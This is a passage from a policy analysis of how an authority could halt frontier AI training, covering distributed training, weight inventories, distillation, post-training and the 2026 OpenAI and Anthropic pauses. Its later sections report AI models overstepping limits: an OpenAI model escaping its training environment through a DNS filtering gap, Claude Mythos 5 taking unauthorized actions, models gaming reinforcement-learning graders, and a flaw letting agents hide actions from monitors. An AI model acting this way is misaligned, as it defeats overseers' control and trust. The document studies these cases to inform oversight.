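A developer could instead divide the model itself, with some layers on one campus and some on another. Losing a campus would then remove part of the model, and the remaining campuses would have to load a stored checkpoint and divide the work again. Restarting would take longer, but the loss would only delay the run unless every copy of the missing layers was lost.

### How loosely coupled training works

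Google researchers have been developing a method, DiLoCo, that avoids most of the exchange between sites. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and only then do the sites combine what they have learned. In the original version everybody still waited for the slowest site. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that wait. Their method, published in April 2026, has these steps:

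1. The developer divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner has a full copy of the model and its own share of the data, and trains without waiting for the others.
2. The software divides the model into 24 fragments of similar size. At every step the learners exchange one fragment with a central program, the synchronizer, so each fragment comes up once in 24 steps. The exchange happens in the background while training continues.
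3. The synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the tests the quorum was one. If there is time to spare, it also allows a short grace period for others to report, and then goes ahead without the rest.
4. The synchronizer compares each reporting learner's fragment with its own global copy, averages the differences and uses the result to update the global copy.
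5. It sends the updated fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own versions and carry on.

The average in the fourth step gives some learners more weight than others:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Both numbers cover the learner's work since it last received that fragment. A learner that processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps gets four times the weight, and an absent learner gets none. A plain average of the learners' changes would also be too short, because the changes point in nearly unrelated directions and partly cancel. With eight learners, the average is only about a third as long as each change. The researchers therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately for most of the model.

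A learner that drops out briefly can resume with its slightly old weights, because the normal exchange soon brings them up to date. After a longer absence, it needs a new copy. It connects to the synchronizer, receives a marker for the current point in the run, and requests the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, which sends them once it has reached that point. The returning learner stores incoming updates until the copy arrives, then applies them in order. The rest of the run continues throughout. A new learner joins in the same way, so a campus that was not already in the run can join it partway through.

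This arrangement is the hardest to stop for an authority with power over one campus, because losing a learner doesn't even stall the others. If the synchronizer stopped, the learners could go on training separately for a while, and the developer could start a replacement from a checkpoint on rented servers, since a synchronizer doesn't need AI chips. To stop such a run, an order has to cover every learner as well as the synchronizer.

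### What Google tested

The researchers wanted a run to survive constant hardware failures, and they tested this mainly by simulation. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, something then fails every 26 seconds. They generated schedules of such failures and imposed them on real training runs that used thousands of chips, not millions. They measured the share of the cluster's time that went into useful training:

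| Simulated chips | Standard method | Elastic standard method | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Douillard's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), compares the 88 percent with the 27 percent. The 58 percent is a fairer comparison, since Google already has the elastic method.

The models were about equally good. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens under the 1.2-million-chip failure schedule averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 with the elastic method, and 58.6 and 59.4 on vision benchmarks. The main comparisons of model size, run without failures, went up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, the text scores were 68.0 and 67.8, and the vision scores were 55.3 and 56.2.

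Two further experiments matter more for a halt than the failure tests do. In one, half of the learners ran on one generation of TPU and half on another, and the slowest were 18 percent behind the fastest. When the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, useful time fell to 84 percent. With a quorum of one and a grace period, useful time was 100 percent and the scores were about the same. The grace period is essential, because without it the average vision score was 25.7 instead of 37.0. A developer that lost its newest campus could therefore bring older chips into the run, at least if they belonged to the same family.

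In the other experiment, the researchers began with four learners and added up to 12 more whenever extra chips were supposed to be available, imitating chips that fall idle at night. With all 12 added, the run finished in 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for the standard method under the same conditions. A developer could use the same technique to replace a halted campus piece by piece.

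Google also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and three in the West. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which Douillard describes as achievable with existing internet links between data centers. The announcement says that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved the extra bandwidth that conventional training would need. Their more informative comparison is with a run that used the same method in a single data center, which went about as fast as the scattered one.

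An authority can't count on a shortage of bandwidth to keep a run on one campus. For a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and eight data centers, the researchers calculate that the standard method needs 198 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo, with its updates compressed to four bits per number, needs 0.84. The requirement grows in proportion to the model's size and shrinks as the steps get longer. A frontier model with a trillion parameters is 200 times as large, and a step in a very large run may take 20 seconds, so both figures rise about tenfold, to roughly 2,000 and 8 gigabits a second. Eight gigabits is a small fraction of what one modern fiber connection can carry, and a company with Microsoft's network could surely provide the five 400-gigabit connections needed for 2,000.

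### What remains unproven at frontier scale

Google's researchers find that this method compares better with standard training as models grow, but Google's largest published test used a 12-billion-parameter model, and frontier models are probably at least a hundred times that size. The researchers also cite a contrary result from 2025, when Acker and colleagues found that their own version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than standard training.

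The original DiLoCo's results get worse as the number of learners increases, because the learners' changes to the model increasingly conflict (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, 2026). The researchers propose a better way of combining the changes, which reduces the problem with up to 128 learners, but they tested it only on models of up to about a billion parameters. The problem may matter little for a developer with a handful of big campuses, since Google saw no clear loss of quality between two and eight learners and only a slight one at 16.

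Long absences are less well understood. In *A Link Budget for Learning What Multi Datacenter Training Needs from Long Haul Fiber*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites that exchange updates over long-distance fiber. In a very small network of 22,000 parameters, missing 2 percent of the exchanges raised the final error by 0.8 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. When each site missed between a fifth and a quarter of the exchanges in long outages, the error rose by about 16 percent. For a language model with 70 million parameters, the error rose by only about 2 percent when sites missed a fifth of the exchanges, but that was a single run that ended long before the model had finished learning.

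In Reddy's experiments, one way of sending updates also let small transmission errors build up, so that the sites' copies of the model drifted apart. The penalty was 0.8 percent after 40 exchanges and 28.6 percent after 640. Restoring identical copies every ten exchanges cut it to 0.9 percent, but a short test would not have shown that this was needed. Reddy identifies one measurement that is still missing, which is how accurately the updates must arrive late in the training of a language model. None of these experiments removed a site permanently, as a halt might.

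Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes more confidently that dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart could carry out one huge pretraining run together, without much increase in training time or construction cost. This conclusion rests on engineering analysis rather than a completed run. When planning a halt, though, the authority should assume that a leading developer can make the method work across a few large campuses. If that assumption is wrong, the order will be broader than necessary, but wrongly assuming the method can't work would let the run continue.

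### How long the loss of one campus delays a run

Suppose a run has T days left, and a halt takes away a share s of its compute for good. The same work now has to fit on the remaining 1 − s, so

new remaining time = T ÷ (1 − s)

With 60 days left on four equal campuses, losing one gives 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 days, a delay of 20. The delay grows faster than the number of campuses halted:

| Campuses halted, out of four | Days to finish | Delay |
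|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 20 days |
| Two | 120 | 60 days |
| Three | 240 | 180 days |
| Four | Never | No limit |

Halting the first campus adds only 20 days of delay, while halting the third adds 120. An authority that can reach only one of the four campuses therefore gets the least valuable part of a complete halt.

Campuses seldom contribute equally to a run, so the delay depends on which one the authority halts. If Google's 12-billion-parameter run had lost the three of its eight learners that were in the West, the rest of the run would have taken 1.6 times as long. Losing the single learner in the Midwest would have made it take only 1.14 times as long.

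Most halts are temporary, which makes the delay even shorter. If a campus that supplies a share s of the run's computing power returns after d days, before the run has finished, the developer loses s × d days of work. A 30-day halt at one of four equal campuses delays the run by seven and a half days.

All these figures assume that the developer accepts the loss. It could instead bring in spare chips, and if it found as many as it had lost, the delay would shrink to the time needed to connect them. It could also keep its deadline and train on less data. If the halt came on the first day of a 60-day run, the three remaining campuses would get through three-quarters of the planned data by the original date. Under DeepMind's fitted scaling law, the model would still get more than 92 percent of the improvement that the full run would have made after the first 1 percent of its data. But the formula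 leaves out the time needed to rearrange the job and any loss of quality from the missing campus.

For a developer with one suitable campus and no spare chips, s is 1 and the run stops for as long as the order lasts. A 30-day halt delays the run by 30 days plus the time to restart. This case probably fits a smaller company that rents one large cluster.

A list of giant campuses leaves out much of the biggest developers' computing power. Prometheus was Meta's only campus above 250,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Epoch AI's data show that four smaller Meta campuses together had about 740,000 by the end of that month, almost as much as Prometheus. Google also had only one campus above 250,000, but it had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents across 14 campuses. Four of those are in and around Omaha, Lincoln and Council Bluffs, close enough together that light in a fiber could cross the area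 in less than a millisecond. Much of this equipment is busy serving users, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they could spare for a training run. But Google has more campuses than anyone else in Epoch AI's data, and it has published the most detailed method for training across scattered campuses.

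## Accounting for copies of the weights

Halting a training run, even at every campus involved, does not affect the models the developer has already finished. Their weights are on thousands of machines, many far from any training campus. An authority that fears an existing model needs to know where the copies are and which ones the developer can still delete.

### Where the copies are

A finished model is first stored at the campus that trained it, alongside the checkpoints from the run. Backup software copies it to at least one other site, in case of a fire or a failed drive. Researchers load it onto their own clusters to test it, train it further or have it write code.

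The inference fleet, the servers that answer customers, holds far more copies than all of these. Every server, or small group of servers, needs a complete set of weights in its chips' memory, and usually has a file stored nearby so that it can restart quickly. A fleet of 25,000 servers may therefore hold 25,000 identical copies. An inventory doesn't need to list each copy, but it should name every site and the owner of the machines there.

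The machines that hold a model's weights often belong to a company other than the developer. By late 2025 customers could buy access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. A cloud company can sell access without holding a copy, by passing each request on to the developer, so a list of sellers is not enough to locate the copies. Where a cloud company does run the model, its technicians can physically reach the machines that hold the weights, even if they have no permission to open the files.

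Product names are an equally poor guide. Rojas lists five Claude models that customers could use in early December 2026: the new Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and version 5.5 of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In general, two products can share one set of weights and differ only in their filters, and a developer can replace a product's weights without changing its name.

Outside evaluators often have no copy of the weights. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks organizations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to seal off the test environment, except for a connection to the model's API (the interface through which programs send it requests). Anthropic can cut that connection at any time. Other evaluators work inside the company. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address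 security*, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. An authority should ask whether this access includes the weight files.

### Why one server is enough

The hypothetical trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at two bytes per weight. Developers commonly round the weights to one byte each for inference, usually with little loss of quality:

10¹² weights × 1 byte = 1 TB

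A server with eight chips of 192 GB each has 1,536 GB of memory. The model fits, with about 536 GB left for the text it is processing. At half a byte per weight, which reduces quality somewhat more, the model would also fit on an older server with eight 80 GB H100s.

Training needs a campus because the chips have to get through trillions of tokens in a few months. Someone who only wants to use the model can process as few tokens as they like. If the server's chips are of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, it does the work of about 20 H100s. Each token takes two operations per weight, and inference tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. At an assumed 20 percent of peak speed, the server produces

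20 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.2 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 2,000 tokens a second.

That is enough to run 40 instances of the model (separate conversations or agents) at once, each at 50 tokens a second. At the $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier, the server costs $40 an hour, or $1 an hour per instance.

A million instances would need 25,000 such servers. These would contain 200,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or nearly all of Stargate Abilene as of June 2026. The same number of instances could run on far fewer servers if the model used only a tenth of its weights for each token, although each server would still have to hold all the weights.

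How much a halt on inference achieves therefore depends on the danger. Closing the large sites removes most of the capacity to run millions of agents that do research or flood the internet. It does not stop someone with a copy of the weights and a single server in a rented room from running a few dozen agents to break into a hospital network, or from getting one good answer to a question about weapons.

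### Copies the developer can and cannot recall

The developer can delete copies on its own machines, and its contracts should let it do the same at cloud companies. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department could do this through one company because the models ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off. The shutdown didn't destroy the weights, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

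A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights and may not even know it exists. Nor can developers recall open-weight models, which they publish for anyone to download. Taking down the download page does not remove the copies people already have. Barnett and colleagues write that once powerful weights reach the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes very challenging.

It might help if developers built models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain to bring out dangerous abilities. Barnett and colleagues give both approaches their lowest readiness rating, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. They give their highest rating to not publishing the weights, but that only works if the weights haven't already been published.

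During any halt, people will therefore still be able to do whatever the best open-weight models allow. Those models may also improve during the halt if developers whom the order doesn't bind keep publishing. A list of published models would also miss some dangerous ones. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military.

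### How capability spreads without the weights

Someone without the weights can still use distillation to copy much of what a model does. They send the model many questions, save the answers and train another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models, for instance to make a smaller version that is cheaper to run. Those who distill a competitor's model without permission often use networks of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) explains.

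Copying a model by training another on its answers takes little data. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each are 20 billion tokens, or about 80 GB of text, less than a tenth of the size of the weights. Training a trillion-parameter model on them takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can do in less than three days. The copier needs a capable model to start from, and the result may imitate the original well only on the kinds of questions the copier asked. But an inspector looking for a terabyte of copied weights would find nothing wrong, because the only data that left the site was answers to apparently ordinary customers.

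On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). They are right that the technique is common, and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is about the scale and the lack of permission, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models to build competitors.

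Accounts differ on how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation is the main reason, halting the leading American run would also slow the Chinese companies, because they would have no better model to copy. They would keep improving at nearly the same pace if it is only a minor reason.

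Developers can make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. In the example above, that would leave between 200 million and 2 billion tokens. The estimate can't include campaigns that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and a distiller with a tenth of the data may keep more than a tenth of the benefit, since the first examples of a skill usually teach the most. Neither better defenses nor a halt on public service can take back answers that a distiller has already saved. Whether an order can reach models derived from those answers is a legal question.

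### Taking an inventory

An inventory covers only the copies that the developer can find, but it gives the authority something to check. The developer and an inspector can put it together in five steps:

1. **List the versions.** The developer lists every set of weights it has kept, including unfinished checkpoints, specialised versions and versions with their safeguards removed for testing. It records a hash of each file. Rounding the weights from two bytes to one changes the whole file, so each converted version needs its own hash, and a search for the original's hash alone would miss them all.
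2. **List the places.** For each version, the developer names the storage systems, backups, research clusters and inference sites that hold it. The inspector compares this list with the records of the software that sends weights to servers, and asks each cloud company for its own list.
3. **List the keys.** The developer states which copies it has encrypted and which people and programs can decrypt them. An inference fleet complicates this step, because its servers have to load usable weights whenever they restart, at any hour, without a human to approve it. Encrypting the stored file also does nothing for a copy in a running server's memory, unless the chips have special protection for data in use.
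4. **Look for departures.** The inspector goes through the network logs for large outbound transfers, and through the access logs for accounts that read a whole weight file without an obvious reason.
5. **Delete and record.** The developer deletes the copies that the order covers, along with any automatic backups of them. If it has encrypted many copies with one key, it can make them all unreadable at once by destroying every copy of that key.

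A deletion record shows only that a particular account issued a command to delete a file at a particular time, and that the storage system reported success. The inspector can test whether the deletion worked by trying to read the file, and can check whether any snapshot or backup remains in the same system. No record can prove that nobody copied the file beforehand. Destroying an encryption key likewise doesn't affect a copy that someone had already decrypted.

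In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. With a reliable version, an inspector could confirm that a developer had replaced a forbidden model with an older one, but only on servers the inspector knows about. Anthropic also aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027. An authority that asked for a full inventory before then might have to wait while staff assembled it from separate systems.

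### What developers did in 2026 to protect the weights

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of its security measures. In April it began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic, the work reduced the number of people and programs that can access systems containing weights without requesting permission each time. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

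Without such a block, a thief could copy out a terabyte over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection in 20 seconds. A thief who had to slow the transfer to 10 megabits per second to avoid detection would need more than nine days, which gives the defenders a decent chance of noticing.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for delaying the next pretraining run, one of which was to improve security for the weights. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Amodei's announcement, reports that Anthropic keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic is also replacing other companies' software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety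 efforts*.

Keeping a sensitive model on a few clusters with few users helps protect it against theft. It also helps with a halt, because the inventory of copies is short and the developer can carry out a deletion order quickly. This advantage shrinks once the developer serves the model to the public.

The strictest protection would be to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. In May Anthropic was skeptical that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to test how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into the corresponding physical security, although it has since added goals for protecting its data centers, which matters more as it builds its own.

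An authority cannot tell from any of this how likely a theft is. Nobody knows how many faults remain after the eighteen thousand repairs, and Anthropic gave no figures for how many accounts can still reach the weights. The company says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale and judged that only level 5 would stop the most capable states. It estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. The post may well predate the 2026 work, but a few months of repairs are unlikely to have closed a gap of that size.

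Simulated cyberattacks would be a more useful measurement. Deutscher reports that Amodei wants outside auditors to run them on AI companies to see whether the weights can be stolen. The results would be most useful to an authority before it orders a halt, because they would indicate how far to trust the developer's inventory.

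## Extending the halt to post-training

After an authority stops a pretraining run and lists the copies of the weights, the developer can still improve the saved base model through post-training, much of it away from the campus. To prevent this, the authority must also halt post-training.

### How post-training improves a base model

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) took the company's finished base model, V3, and trained it with reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers software could check. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

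At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The software scored every attempt and compared it with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

It then adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the 16 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The run took 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts.

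Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting ability is new. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this kind of training as unlocking an ability that pretrained models already have. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave base models many tries at each problem and found that, with enough of them, the models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained further with reinforcement learning.

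The distinction matters less for a halt than it may seem, because greater reliability alone makes a model more dangerous. If a break-in takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent, it succeeds about three times in five.

### Why the work can spread to other sites

In reinforcement learning, only updating the weights needs a fast network. Generating the attempts is a large part of the work, and other sites can do it.

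On the earlier figures (two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on it, at 20 and 50 percent of a chip's peak speed), the relative chip time for each token is

generating: 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10
training: 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12

Generation therefore takes about 45 percent of the chip time. If the developer discards half of the attempts, perhaps because every attempt at a question got the same score, that share rises to about 63 percent.

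The company Prime Intellect tested how far this work can spread. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, in which outside contributors in many places supplied the machines that generated attempts. Those machines did about four and a half times as much computation as the ones updating the weights. Each new set of weights was 62 GB and took about 14 minutes to reach the contributors' machines, which used slightly outdated weights in the meantime. The finished model was only a little better than the one Prime Intellect started from, so the test shows that the arrangement works but not that it brings large gains.

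A frontier developer could do the same with ordinary connections between its own sites. Sending the hypothetical trillion-parameter model to another site once an hour, at one byte per weight, takes about 2.2 gigabits a second of bandwidth. The attempts come back as text, and 10,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each total about 2 GB. By the earlier estimate, conventional pretraining of the same model across several campuses would need roughly 2,000 gigabits a second.

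### How much compute post-training takes

DeepSeek's early figures support the common claim that post-training needs far less compute than pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and the model's original post-training at 5,000. The R1 work took another 147,000 chip-hours, mostly on 512 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the R1 work would cost $294,000 and pretraining $5.3 million. Neither figure includes earlier experiments.

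Developers then began to spend much more on reinforcement learning. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used its 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". A chart at the launch showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. xAI gave no chip-hours, and a launch chart is weak evidence for an exact ratio, but the company was plainly describing much more reinforcement learning than R1 had received. DeepSeek's spending on post-training also grew relative to pretraining, and its December 2025 report on V3.2 gives a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining.

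| Model | Year | Post-training compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | More than 10% |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | 1.7% |

There is less evidence about the leading models of 2026. OpenAI did not give the size of the large reinforcement learning run that it held back in August. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that reinforcement learning uses between a tenth as much compute as pretraining and the same amount, though this is a guess from the 2025 figures. The authority should ask the developer for the actual number.

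The old claim therefore still holds for fine-tuning (short further training, often on example answers) and for small reasoning runs such as R1, but no longer for the largest reinforcement learning runs.

### Moving a small stage to a small cluster

Suppose the hypothetical trillion-parameter model has finished its 70 days of pretraining, and the developer plans a reinforcement learning stage with 5 percent as much compute. That stage alone would use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the total training compute at which European rules presume a systemic risk.

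Then an authority closes the campus, and the developer moves the stage to 10,000 H100s elsewhere. With the mix of generation and training above, the chips average about 36 percent of their peak speed, so the stage takes

1.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.36 × 86,400) ≈ 49 days.

The stage would have taken about five days on the original 100,000 chips, so closing the campus permanently delays the developer by roughly 44 days. If the developer had 50,000 chips elsewhere, the stage would take ten days and the delay would be five.

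The smaller cluster draws about 16 megawatts and has about 2 percent of the computing power that Stargate Abilene had in June 2026. It can also be split across sites. If other sites generate the attempts, only about 5,500 chips need a fast network.

A reinforcement learning run as large as the pretraining run would take more than two and a half years on 10,000 chips, so closing big campuses can still delay it a great deal. To halt a smaller post-training stage, an order has to cover the model wherever the developer trains it.

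### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI has imposed a halt of this kind on itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

OpenAI paused because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Forlini, that policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level until it had worked out further safeguards. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the level. In early August it stated that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", as quoted in an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. The company confirmed that the model met the threshold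 only on September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI wrote in its August 18 post that during the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, engineers strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended monitoring to more of the work. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the pause. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, reported that this run was for a future model, not for Astra.

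During the halt, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to collect the evidence it wanted before starting the big run. Forlini reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath that the company had shifted a lot of compute to alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) and to the new monitoring systems.

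OpenAI restarted workloads (individual training runs, evaluations and experiments) one at a time. It first restored a limited, more secure way for models to execute code, then checked whether each workload could resume safely. Any workload involving Astra or cybersecurity had to meet the strictest requirements, including stronger isolation from the internet and from other internal systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first.

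Monitoring also became a condition for running all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers.

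This was a serious intervention, and OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought great cost and delays to its frontier research. But OpenAI itself chose the scope, conditions and evidence, and it released Astra in early September.

### When training resumed, and on what evidence

OpenAI had to stop again within weeks. On September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

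The September pause was broader than the one in August, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with more alignment work. This is a sensible precaution when reinforcement learning goes wrong, because the latest checkpoint may retain the behavior that caused the problem. If the new run starts from the same base model, the developer loses only the post-training.

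OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. That happened on October 1, less than a week after the announcement. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that both reinforcement learning and internal inference restarted that day. (KSL dates the escape to September 2, perhaps a slip for the 20th.)

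The evidence came mainly from an exercise in which OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also barred frontier training from accessing the internet.

Neither BNN Bloomberg nor KSL mentions the large run on hold since August. It may have been part of the October restart, but OpenAI's announcement that frontier reinforcement learning had resumed does not confirm this. An authority in the same position should give each run on hold a name, so that the developer has to report when that run starts.

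The outside evidence was weaker. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

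OpenAI itself has proposed a higher standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published three days before the restart, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an organized argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Even modest documentation would give an authority something to read and dispute before it lifts a halt.

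### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause at the start of September. Nolan wrote that, after two incidents reported in late July, the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model continued to mistake its environment for a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

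Both companies traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks and graders that models train on. Training in these environments can teach a model to get a high score in ways its developers never intended. Both companies added monitoring and brought in METR to review the incidents. Anthropic's pause was longer, but OpenAI's is the better template for an order because OpenAI described in more detail which work stopped and how it restarted.

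Anthropic's disclosure also shows how little outsiders can learn from a developer's silence. In mid-August the company maintained that its guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed its own pause, which lasted several weeks and so may well have been under way when it made that claim. Axios also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control.

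Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Neither pause met that standard, because outsiders heard about them late and could not check them.

### Writing the halt

An order can use OpenAI's approach of sorting work by model and type, and add rules that a company doesn't need when it halts its own work.

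1. **Name the base model.** The order should list the hashes of its saved versions and forbid further training on any of them, or on any derived model, at every site. It should apply to cloud companies and contractors as well as to the developer. Hashes alone are not enough, because a developer can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior while the original file stays exactly the same.

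2. **Define further training.** The definition should include adapters, averaging checkpoints and training another model on this one's outputs. It should also include generating attempts for later training. Otherwise the developer could spend the halt collecting and grading millions of attempts, and update the weights the day it ends. Old attempts are less useful for reinforcement learning, but they make good examples to imitate. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on some 800,000 saved examples, most of them produced by an earlier stage of the same model.

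3. **Set an allowance for small runs.** For the hypothetical model, 0.1 percent of pretraining compute would be 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a day's work for 10,000 H100s or five months' work for 64. The allowance should cover all runs on the base model together. If it applied to each run separately, a developer could split the 5 percent stage into 50 legal pieces, each starting where the last one ended.

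4. **Exempt safety work by a stated test.** Before such a run, the developer should write down the fault it wants to fix or the question it wants to answer, and explain why a less capable model would not do. The run should take place in isolation. Testers outside the team should measure the model's performance on an agreed set of dangerous tasks before and after, and stop the run if it improves by more than an agreed margin. No product or later training run should use the new weights until the authority approves.

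5. **List what has to happen before work resumes.** For each held run, the list should name the safeguards, the tests and whoever will check the results. "When we are confident" is not a condition that anyone else can verify.

The size of the allowance is a matter of judgment. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold may be reasonable for assigning legal duties, but a halt that used it would have let DeepSeek run the R1 training six times.

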